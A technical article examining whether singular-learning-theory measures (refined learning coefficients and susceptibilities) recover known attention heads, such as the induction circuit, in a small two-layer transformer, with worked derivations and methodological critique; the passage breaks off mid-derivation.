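# Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions tested on known transformer circuits

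## The small language model, its known heads and the weights around it

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory describes a trained network by the shape of its loss around the trained weights. Its best-known measure, the local learning coefficient, reduces that shape to a single number. Two newer measures keep more detail. A susceptibility measures how one part of a network responds to a small shift in the data, and a Bayesian influence function measures how one piece of data affects the network's loss on another.

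Such quantities are hard to check because nobody has a full description of how a large language model works. Researchers therefore usually compute them on a small network whose parts they have already studied by other means, and see whether the same parts stand out. Most of this work comes from one circle of researchers at the research organisation Timaeus and the University of Melbourne, and most of it uses one small transformer.

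### The model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It has two attention layers with eight heads each and 3,355,016 weights in total. It has no MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons found between the attention layers of a full-sized language model. They chose this design because earlier work had shown that two attention layers alone are enough for an interesting circuit to form. They trained the model on a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. Training took 50,000 steps, covered about 5 billion tokens and lasted around six hours on one graphics processor.

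Tokens are the pieces into which a program cuts text before the model receives it. This model has only 5,000 of them, so many ordinary words come in several pieces. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/(K−1)) Σ log p(t_{k+1} | t_1, …, t_k), summed over k = 1, …, K−1,

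where K is the length of the text, here up to 1,024 tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. Blind guessing among 5,000 tokens would cost about 8.5.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. The model keeps a vector of 256 numbers for each position. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one. These weights are its attention pattern, and researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then takes a weighted mix of the vectors at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Heads in the second layer receive vectors that include what the first layer added, which is how two heads can work together. Each head has about 33,000 learned weights of its own. The sixteen heads make up about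 a sixth of the network, and nearly all the rest is in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

Heads go by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 of the second layer.

### The induction pattern and its circuit

In the text "Mr. Dursley sold drills, and Mrs. Dursley", the tokenizer splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model has little basis for predicting "urs" after the first "D", but a strong one after the second, because the same pair occurred a few words earlier. This is an induction pattern. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a token sequence u v U u v, where U is any stretch of text and v follows u at most 5% of the time in the data as a whole. The frequency condition excludes pairs that the model could complete from general knowledge of the language.

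The circuit that completes such patterns needs one head in each layer.

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in layer 0 attends one position back, to "D", and adds information about "D" to the vector at "urs". That vector now encodes both the token at this position and the token before it.
2. At the second "D", an induction head in layer 1 compares the current token with what the earlier vectors hold about their predecessors. The match is at the first "urs", so the head attends there.
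3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position into the vector at the second "D", and the probability of "urs" as the next token goes up.

Nothing in these steps depends on what the tokens mean, so the circuit should work on random strings too. Hoogland and colleagues used this to find the heads. They generated 10,000 random sequences and measured how much attention each head, at the last token, gave to the token just before it. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 scored high. They then generated another 10,000 random sequences with a planted pair "A B" in the first half and a second "A" in the second half, and measured how strongly each head attended back from the second "A" to the earlier occurrence. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 scored high. (They describe the target of that attention as the first "A" itself. For the copying in step 3 the head has to attend to the token after it, and later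 work by the same group describes induction heads that way.)

They also had evidence from the weights. A composition score compares the directions a first-layer head writes to with the directions a second-layer head reads from. It is the size of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of the matrices' sizes. The scores between the later previous-token heads and the later induction heads began to rise before any of these heads had its final attention pattern. As the attention scores rose, between roughly steps 6,500 and 17,000, the model became better at predicting tokens late in a text than tokens near its start, as one would expect from a circuit that uses repetition.

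### How the other heads got their labels

The labels for the remaining heads are based mainly on ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and recording how much the loss rises. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation with the component's output on some unrelated text.

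In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) mean-ablated each head and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most across 100,000 samples of training text. A program then checked each token against four classes in a fixed order and assigned it to the first that fit: induction patterns, matching brackets, phrases with a gap (such as "prevent … from"), and unbroken phrases (such as "Chamber of Commerce"). The researchers labeled each head by the class that accounted for most of its tokens, and checked examples by hand. They call short common phrases, with or without a gap, "multigrams". Their "brackets" also include quotation marks, "neither … nor", and a question word with its question mark.

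| Heads | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Attention to the preceding token |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Attention almost entirely to its own position |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Attention back to the earlier pair; ablation harms repeated pairs |
| 1:0 to 1:5 | Layer-1 multigram | Ablation harms short common phrases |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Layer-0 multigram | Ablation harms short common phrases |
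| 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Bracket-matching (also multigram) | Ablation harms closing brackets and similar endings |

All of these labels date from 2024, before anyone had measured a susceptibility on the model, so the heads are "known" in that sense and can serve as a test. Some of the labels are considerably more reliable than others.

The label for head 1:5 is very clear, since matching brackets and quotation marks explain 98% of its most affected tokens. The figure is 43% for 1:3 and only 23% for 0:7, whose label depends on the researchers' judgement that many of the unexplained tokens were bracket-like cases the program had missed. A more selective experiment gives some further support for 0:7. Wang and colleagues used path patching to ablate the output of the layer-0 multigram heads to 1:5 while leaving every other route through the network intact. By the end of training, this raised the loss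 on nested brackets but made little difference on simple ones. Head 1:5 therefore seems to depend on layer 0 for nested brackets, but the experiment removed the layer-0 multigram heads together, so it does not show how much 0:7 contributes.

Head 0:5 has the weakest case for belonging to the induction circuit. Its attention pattern is clear, but Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand its role, and the composition they reported for it was with the layer-1 multigram heads. Baker and colleagues still count it as part of the circuit, so a test that "recovers the induction circuit" in their sense recovers four heads with good independent evidence for their membership and a fifth whose membership is closer to a convention.

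Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a paper from outside the Timaeus group, point out that the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, which components are removed together, and how the output is scored. Ablation can also fail to reveal a head's role when a backup head takes over its work. In the small model, the three kinds of ablation mostly agreed on the shape of each head's history, but the induction head 1:6 stood out much less clearly than 1:7.

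The labels also describe the heads only at the end of one training run. At step 8,500, head 0:7 was still helping to complete words like "transformation" and had little to do with brackets. Wang and colleagues trained three more networks from different random starting points. Each had a current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, but two of the four runs had only one previous-token head and one induction head. As expected, heads with the same role were numbered differently from run to run.

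A head is known if its attention and the effects of ablating it point to the same job. This evidence does not fully explain what the head computes. George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet wrote both the papers that assigned the labels and the first paper that tested susceptibilities against them.

### A distribution over nearby weights

Attention patterns and ablation concern the activations of a network, the numbers that flow through it as it processes a text. The measures from singular learning theory concern its weights. They begin from Bayesian statistics, which replaces the single trained setting w* with a probability distribution over all settings w. The tempered posterior is

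p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) φ(w),

where L(w) is the expected loss, n is the number of data samples, φ is a prior distribution over weights and β is an inverse temperature. With β = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian form. A smaller β flattens the distribution and lets in settings with higher loss. Since n and β appear only as a product, one can read nβ as an effective amount of data.

For a network with millions of weights nobody can sample from this distribution as a whole, and for the present purpose nobody wants to. The interest is in one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The local posterior therefore replaces the general prior with a Gaussian term centred on the checkpoint:

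p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours low loss, and the second penalises distance from w* with strength γ. In practice, the average loss L_n on a finite dataset replaces L.

To draw weights from the local posterior, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It resembles ordinary training with noise added on purpose. Starting from w*, each step picks a small random batch of data, computes the batch loss L_m, and sets

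w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + noise,

where ε is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε for every weight. The gradient pulls towards lower loss, the γ term pulls back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps the weights from settling. With small steps and a long enough run, the settings visited along the way are approximately draws from the local posterior, and averaging any function over them estimates its posterior average.

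Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, with four separate runs of 200 steps. With γ = 200, the Gaussian term alone would let each weight stray by about 0.07. A few hundred steps may not explore the region properly, which is a serious concern for every result that relies on this sampler.

### The learning coefficient

Suppose w* is a local minimum of the loss. Choose a small tolerance ε (a loss now, no longer a step size) and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the learning coefficient says how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's general result to the neighbourhood of one minimum: for small ε,

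V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Put another way, it takes λ more bits of information to specify weights that are twice as close to the best loss. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

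Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is the average excess loss under the local posterior, multiplied by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

A short calculation shows why this should work. Take m = 1 and ignore the Gaussian term. If V(ε) grows like ε^λ, then the volume at excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior weights this volume by exp(−nβε). The excess loss then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues reach the same result from an expansion of the Bayesian marginal likelihood, which leads them to recommend β = 1/log n.

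Ji and colleagues give a useful small example. Let a model have two parameters, u and v, with excess loss

K(u, v) = (u + v)².

Raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change K. The settings with K < ε are those with |u + v| < √ε, which form a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's length depends on the size of the neighbourhood and its width is proportional to √ε, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. For the loss u² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. Both models have two parameters, but in the first the data determine only u + v.

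Without the Gaussian term, the estimator also gives 1/2. Under exp(−nβ(u + v)²) the sum u + v is Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The Gaussian term lowers the estimate. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues give a formula in which a direction of curvature μ contributes ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ). In the example μ = 4, so with nβ = 30 and γ = 200 the estimate is 0.19. A direction contributes close to the full ½ only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ, which is about 7 here, so at settings like these λ̂ reflects curvature as well as the exponent.

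### Why the geometry is singular

In a regular statistical model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the Fisher information (the curvature of the divergence between the model's predictions before and after a small parameter change) is positive in every direction. The loss is therefore approximately quadratic near a minimum, and it rises in every direction. With d parameters, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε^(d/2), however steeply the loss rises, so λ = d/2 at every minimum. If the small transformer were regular, its λ would be about 1.68 million.

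A model is singular when either condition fails. In the example above, all four entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K, are 2. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the strip. The Laplace approximation, a standard tool, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian matched to the curvature at the minimum. It fails here because its formula contains the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined when the determinant is zero.

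A change of coordinates turns this example into an ordinary one-parameter bowl with one unused direction, so counting the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues gives the right answer. That count fails for two other losses that Hoogland and colleagues compare, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴. At the origin, both have a Hessian of all zeros, so no measure computed from it can tell them apart, but their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The coefficients differ because they depend on how each loss rises through its higher-order terms when the second derivatives are zero.

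How well the estimator captures this in a real network is only partly known. Lau and colleagues compared it with exact values in deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinearity, and the two agreed closely up to 100 million parameters. No exact values exist for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the numbers. The definition also assumes a local minimum, and there is no clear way to confirm that a given checkpoint is one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), another outside paper, proposes measuring volume by the change in a network's predictions instead of its loss, partly to avoid what it calls "an ad-hoc localizing term", the Gaussian that holds the sampler near w*.

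A regular model has λ = d/2 whatever the data, but in a singular model λ also depends on the data distribution, as Lau and colleagues note. The geometry around a fixed set of weights can therefore change when the data change.

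## What learning coefficients show about the same heads

Researchers measured learning coefficients on the small transformer before anyone measured a susceptibility on it. Hoogland and colleagues computed one coefficient for the whole network at each checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues computed one for each head on a chosen kind of text. The per-head coefficients give far more information and are much harder for a newer measure to improve on.

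### One number per checkpoint

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of all the weights together at checkpoints throughout training, using 20 sampling runs of 200 steps for each checkpoint. Computing the whole curve took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They then looked for plateaus, where the curve is briefly flat, and treated each one as the boundary between two stages of training.

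The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. With n data samples, the posterior probability of the region around a minimum w* is roughly exp(−F), where

F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n.

Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A's but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The posterior concentrates on the simpler region A until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about n = 9,100, when it moves to B and the coefficient jumps. Ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the coefficient should level off between changes of structure.

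The plateaus gave five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Coefficient | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Rises | Learns common phrases and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | Mostly stops rising | None found |

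The induction circuit therefore forms in LM3 and LM4, although its heads start to compose in LM2. The loss curve does not show these boundaries clearly, so the coefficient adds information. Some of the matching changes are sharp. For example, removing the model's information about position made almost no difference to the loss until step 900.

But the match is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them, and such a search will often find some in a network that is learning quickly. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis and the threshold for calling a stretch flat.

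Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five training runs they compared. Wang and colleagues, who compared four runs including the original, report that some had no LM3 stage in which the coefficient falls. The theory also explains this fall least well of any part of the curve, since in the standard Bayesian account the coefficient rises as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of the fall an open problem.

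There is a more basic difficulty with any such curve. A checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not a minimum, and Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what the usual estimator returns when the loss is simply a slope with gradient g. The local posterior is then a Gaussian whose centre has slid downhill from the checkpoint by (nβ/γ)g. The average loss is below the checkpoint's own loss, and the estimate comes out as

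λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 30 and γ = 200 this is −4.5‖g‖², but a true learning coefficient is never negative. Cai therefore treats estimates in mid-training as responses at a particular scale, which depend on γ and the reference loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values with a strong enough Gaussian term but could not explain why the method works away from a minimum. A bend in the curve is good evidence that something changed near that step, but weaker evidence that λ itself changed.

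Even a perfect estimate of the learning coefficient would not show where a change took place. If the excess loss were a sum of sixteen terms, one for each head's weights, the learning coefficients of the terms would add up to the total. A total of 100 could be divided among the heads in any way, and a rise of 5 in one head would cancel a fall of 5 in another. The coefficient also would not show which kinds of text the change affected, because the loss is an average over every kind of text in the training set. Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to find when LM3 and LM4 occurred in training, but they identified the heads that formed in those stages by measuring attention on random sequences.

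### One curve per head

Wang and colleagues divided the weights into those of one component, v, and all the rest, u. They held u at its trained value u* and let only v vary. They also let the loss ℓ′ be an average over any data distribution q′, whether or not the model was trained on it. The refined learning coefficient is

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0,

where V is the space of the component's weights and vol(t) is the volume of settings v near v* whose loss ℓ′(u*, v) is within t of ℓ′(u*, v*). This is the same volume law as for the whole network, applied to one component. To estimate the coefficient, the sampler moves only the component's weights and takes its gradients and losses from q′.

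The learning coefficients of the sixteen heads, computed on the training data, start out alike and then separate. In all four runs, the multigram heads' coefficients began to fall after LM2, even when the whole model's coefficient did not, which supports the point about cancellation.

At the end of training, the layer-1 heads that had memorised more distinct phrases had higher learning coefficients (λ), and the induction and bracket heads had lower ones. This fits the interpretation of λ as a measure of information, since a long list of phrases takes more bits to specify than a rule for copying.

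Wang and colleagues used code from GitHub as the second kind of data. Code often repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on the training data, and heads that process phrases rarely found in code to have lower ones. Both expectations held in layer 1.

The code curves also separated the two induction heads, whose coefficients finished nearly identical on the training data. On code, the coefficient for 1:6 was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most when each head was ablated, and those for 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters. These were selected examples, so I think it is likely, but not established, that 1:6 specialises in code.

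A difference in timing has better support. The code curve of 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. To test this difference, the researchers ablated one induction head at a time and tracked how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The improvement came several thousand steps earlier with only 1:7 working than with only 1:6 working.

Changing the data without restricting the weights was much less informative. For most datasets, including scientific abstracts and several human languages, the whole model's learning coefficient curve kept roughly the same shape and moved up or down. The exception was code, where the growth of induction stood out more.

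Another experiment used the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer as the data. Such a model can complete simple phrases but is too shallow for the induction circuit. During LM3, the coefficients of the layer-0 multigram heads on these predictions began to fall while those of the layer-1 heads rose. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the layer-0 heads were shifting from completing simple phrases to supporting layer 1, and they tested this with the path-patching experiment on nested brackets. The refined coefficient can thus point to a mechanism that researchers weren't looking for, although testing this one required an ablation.

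### How well the curves sort the heads

Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the training data to its curve on code, giving one list of numbers per head. They grouped the heads using K-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. They treated the two layers separately and also tried three other algorithms, which mostly agreed. The usual scores for choosing the number of groups did not work with only eight curves in a layer, so they chose the number by eye.

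| Layer | Number of groups | Groups | Fit with the ablation and attention labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1:6, 1:7; and 1:0 to 1:5 | Exact: induction and multigram |
| 1 | 4 | 1:6, 1:7; 1:3, 1:5; 1:1, 1:2; 1:0, 1:4 | Bracket heads pair up; the last two pairs match no clear difference in labels |
| 0 | 2 | 0:0, 0:1, 0:4, 0:5; and 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | One multigram head, 0:0, is in the wrong group |
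| 0 | 3 | As above, but either 0:0 or 0:5 splits off | Depends on the algorithm |

The layer-1 result is strong. All four algorithms found the two induction heads, which a random choice of two heads out of eight would do one time in 28. Wang and colleagues write that the groups coincide with the types of head, which is right for layer 1 but overstates the match in layer 0.

Head 0:0 probably looks misplaced in the grouping because its role changed during training. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it became an ordinary multigram head only later. The labels describe heads at the end of training, whereas the grouping uses their whole history.

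In one version of the layer-0 result, 0:0 splits off and leaves 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 as a group. Baker and colleagues later counted exactly these layer-0 heads as part of the induction circuit. Together with 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, the refined coefficient can therefore pick out all five heads, but only with a favourable choice of algorithm and number of groups. It also puts them in two separate groups and doesn't show that they work together.

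The groups also carried over fairly well to other training runs. Wang and colleagues assigned the heads of their three other networks to the groups fitted to the original run. Most heads fell into the group their behaviour suggested. In one network, though, a previous-token head fell into the current-token group, and in another the current-token head did not stand out at all.

All of this needed curves over training. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. They also assigned the labels and chose the number of groups within the same project, so the test was not blind.

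### The baseline that matters

The learning coefficient of the whole model gives no value to individual heads, so any measure that does, even a poor one, will be better at finding the induction circuit. The two are worth comparing only on how precisely they date the circuit's formation.

The refined coefficient is a serious alternative to susceptibility for sorting the heads. It has a value for every head, varies with the kind of text, and already separates the induction heads from the rest of layer 1. A head's susceptibility is, up to a scale factor, the rate at which its refined coefficient changes as the data shift. If susceptibilities sort the heads no better than refined coefficients do, any advantage they have must lie elsewhere, for instance in what they show about single tokens. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with losses and with the effects of ablation, but they did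 not test whether susceptibilities sort the heads better than refined coefficients do.

A first comparison of the two measures would take little computation, because both could come from the same samples. Baker and colleagues' susceptibility estimator uses samples in which only one head's weights move, and it averages the excess loss over them. Multiplying that average by nβ gives the head's refined learning coefficient on the training data. The published results for the two measures come from different samples. Baker and colleagues used γ = 300 where Wang and colleagues had used 200, and for single tokens they also halved the number of draws and used smaller batches.

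Computing time is harder to equalise. A refined coefficient on a new dataset needs a new sampling run, because the sampler has to follow the gradients of that dataset's loss. Susceptibilities to many datasets can share one set of samples, so each new dataset needs only some extra evaluations of the loss. A test should report this saving in computing time separately from accuracy. Susceptibilities still take a lot of computing time when calculated token by token. Baker and colleagues needed about 200 hours of A100 time for one network at one checkpoint, as much as the whole-model curve took for an entire training run.

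The number of outputs matters just as much. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset. For thirteen subsets of the Pile and sixteen heads, that makes over four million numbers at a single checkpoint, while the refined coefficients on the training data and on code total 32. Millions of numbers contain many more patterns, so there is a better chance that one resembles a known circuit. A fair test would compute both measures for the same heads, datasets and checkpoints, then sort the heads by the same method. With thirteen datasets, each measure would give 208 numbers per checkpoint.

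Finally, researchers should settle the labels and the scoring rule before anyone sees the results. Baker and colleagues partly did this by taking their labels from the earlier work. Researchers should also settle the doubtful cases in advance, above all whether head 0:5 belongs to the circuit and whether head 0:0 counts as an error. The best test would use new training runs, with labels from people who have seen neither measure. For now these would have to be runs of small models, because Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, the usual sampler settings move the weights so far that the model's predictions change.

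## Susceptibility defined and worked through

A susceptibility measures how a quantity, such as a head's average excess loss, begins to change when the data shift from one kind of text towards another, whereas a refined learning coefficient describes the head on one kind of text. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material's magnetisation to a weak external field. In the version Baker and colleagues developed for neural networks, the shift in the data replaces the field.

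### The definition

Let q be the distribution of the training data and q′ some other distribution, such as code from GitHub. The mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

contains a share h of the new data. The expected loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions. If L′ is the expected loss on q′, and ΔL = L′ − L, then the loss on the mixture is

L_h(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w).

Now take any function f(w) of the weights, called an observable. Its posterior average depends on h, because the posterior does:

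E_h[f] = ∫ f(w) exp(−nβL_h(w)) φ(w) dw / ∫ exp(−nβL_h(w)) φ(w) dw.

The susceptibility of f to the shift towards q′ is the rate of change of this average at h = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · dE_h[f]/dh at h = 0.

For a trained network, the posterior is the local one, and its checkpoint w* stays fixed as the data shift. A susceptibility therefore describes how the distribution over weights near w* would respond to new data. We need a further assumption to conclude that training on those data would change the network in the same way.

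A short calculation avoids the sampling from many slightly different posteriors that the definition seems to require. We write N(h) for the numerator above and Z(h) for the denominator.

1. Differentiating the exponential with respect to h brings down a factor −nβΔL(w).
2. Therefore N′(0)/Z(0) = −nβE[fΔL], where E is the average over the unshifted posterior.
3. In the same way, Z′(0)/Z(0) = −nβE[ΔL].
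4. The quotient rule gives dE_h[f]/dh = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβE[fΔL] + nβE[f]E[ΔL].
5. Dividing by nβ gives χ = −(E[fΔL] − E[f]E[ΔL]) = −Cov(f, ΔL).

This is why susceptibilities to many datasets can share one set of draws. Adding a little of q′ multiplies each draw's weight by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), so draws that do badly on the new data lose weight. If f tends to be high in those draws, its average falls and χ is negative. If f is the loss on some example, the covariance is essentially a Bayesian influence function.

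A covariance of this kind can reveal structure that nobody has inspected directly. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, give the physics example of a simulated 20 × 20 grid of small magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. They built a wall down the middle with a gap one site wide, chose one magnet in the left half, and computed its covariance with the total magnetisation of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half could be 25 or more times larger than with the right, which was enough to tell which side of the wall the magnet was on. Near the temperature at which the whole grid begins to align, the ratio fell towards 1, although the wall was still there. The counterpart of temperature for a neural network is nβ, and a poor choice of nβ could also hide structure.

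The size of χ depends on how far q′ is from q, because a step of h = 0.01 towards a very different dataset is a larger change than the same step towards a similar one. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the magnitudes of susceptibilities to different datasets.

### One head and one token

To obtain a susceptibility for a single head, call the head's weights v and all the others u. The observable is

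f_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)].

The Dirac delta δ holds every weight outside the head at its trained value, leaving the excess loss when only the head's weights move. The average of this excess loss gives the refined learning coefficient.

The data can be narrowed down in the same way. Let q′ put all its probability on one token y after one context x, and let ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w) be the loss on that token. The per-token susceptibility is

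χ_C(x, y) = −Cov(f_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Averaging these values over any distribution q′ gives the head's susceptibility to q′. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that averaging them over the training distribution q gives zero, because shifting q towards itself leaves it unchanged.

Baker and colleagues used the per-token values to find out why the previous-token head 0:1 had an unusually negative susceptibility to GitHub code. They compared its values with those of head 0:0 on about 163,000 tokens of code. For 0:0, the positive values added up to 171,561 and the negative ones to −145,342, giving a mean of 0.16. For 0:1, the totals were 139,458 and −205,255, giving a mean of −0.40. Spaces, which are very common in code, averaged −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. That difference accounted for about 17,000 of the 60,000 gap between the negative totals.

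Susceptibility depends on the context as well as the token. In scientific papers, head 0:0 had positive values on "to" as an ordinary English word but negative values where "to" was part of a typesetting command for an arrow.

### An example with one weight

Suppose the head has a single weight w, with trained value 0, and let

L = aw²/2 and ℓ_xy = bw²/2 + gw.

The average loss has its minimum at 0. The loss on the single token has curvature b and gradient g there, so it need not have its own minimum at the same place. The local posterior is proportional to exp(−(nβa + γ)w²/2), which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

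s² = 1/(nβa + γ).

The observable is aw²/2, and ℓ_xy − L is (b − a)w²/2 + gw. For this Gaussian, Cov(w², w²) = 2s⁴ and Cov(w², w) = 0, so

χ = −a(b − a)s⁴/2.

Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With a = 2, this gives s² = 1/360.

| b | χ | Average effect on the token of moving the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Raises its loss more than the average loss |
| 2 | 0 | Raises its loss as much as the average loss |
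| 0 | +1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| −2 | +3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Lowers its loss |

The definition gives nearly the same answer without the covariance formula. If a tenth of the data consists of the token with b = 6, the curvature of the mixed loss is 2.4 and the variance falls from 1/360 to 1/372. The average of aw²/2 falls by 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing this change by nβh = 3 gives −3.0 × 10⁻⁵, close to the derivative in the table.

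The susceptibility does not depend on the gradient g. The gradient shifts the centre of the posterior by an amount proportional to h, but near the minimum the average loss depends only on the square of that shift, which is negligible for small h. A token could therefore have a very large gradient with respect to the head and still have a susceptibility of zero.

### The link with the refined learning coefficient

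Baker and colleagues also relate the susceptibility to a difference of refined learning coefficients. If the observable is the excess loss on the shifted data, so that it changes along with the posterior, then approximating the derivative by a small step δh gives

[λ̂(q_δh, C) − λ̂(q, C)] / ((nβ)² δh),

where λ̂(q, C) is the estimated coefficient of head C on data q. But in the definition of χ the observable is always the excess loss on the original data. This difference can reverse the sign.

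In the example with b = 6, the estimated coefficient is ½ · nβa/(nβa + γ). It rises when the new data raise the curvature, and its rate of change divided by (nβ)² is +1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The susceptibility is −3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The signs differ because the new data constrain the weight more tightly, which raises its coefficient on those data but also makes the weight vary less, lowering its average excess loss on the old data. The two numbers differ by the average of ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*) divided by nβ, which is +1.9 × 10⁻⁴ here. Susceptibilities and changes in refined coefficients therefore come from the same geometry, but rescaling one does not give the other.

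### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues take a negative standardised value to mean that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, and they say that the head "expresses" the token. They take a positive value to mean that such changes tend to make the token more probable, and they say that the head "suppresses" it.

To standardise the values, they subtract each head's mean over all the tokens in the table and divide by its standard deviation. The raw sign is a poor guide, as one can see by splitting the covariance:

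χ_C(x, y) = −Cov(f_C, ℓ_xy) + Cov(f_C, L).

The last term is positive and does not depend on the token, so even a token that the head does not affect, like the one with b = 0 above, gets a positive value. The heads also differ in scale, so without standardising, a few heads with large values would dominate any joint analysis.

Subtracting the mean removes the last term, but it also removes the mean of −Cov(f_C, ℓ_xy). Zero on the new scale therefore marks the average token in the table, not one the head has no effect on. If the tokens came from q itself, the mean would already be zero and subtracting it would change nothing, so the token with b = 0 would still count as suppressed. Baker and colleagues took equal numbers of tokens from each dataset, so their means need not be zero. A positive standardised value shows that the token depends on the head less than the average token does. Only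 the uncentred covariance, −Cov(f_C, ℓ_xy), could show that the head suppresses it.

Some evidence counts against reading "suppression" literally. Each head's output has a direct effect on the score of each possible next token, which can be computed from the weights alone. If positive susceptibilities meant suppression in this sense, they should go with negative direct effects. Baker and colleagues checked this for every head and found almost no relation, and the sign of the slope varied from head to head. The test leaves out indirect effects through other heads, so it doesn't rule out a more complicated kind of suppression, but it is a reason to use the word cautiously.

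### Many weights, and when the gradient returns

For a head with many weights, let A be the Hessian of the average loss with respect to those weights, B the Hessian of the token's loss, and Σ = (nβA + γI)⁻¹ the covariance matrix of the local posterior, where I is the identity matrix. If both losses are quadratic and w* is a minimum of the average loss, the standard formula for the covariance of two quadratic functions of a Gaussian gives

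χ = −½ tr[AΣ(B − A)Σ].

Along the directions in which A is diagonal, with curvatures a_i, this becomes

χ = −½ Σ_i a_i(b_i − a_i)/(nβa_i + γ)²,

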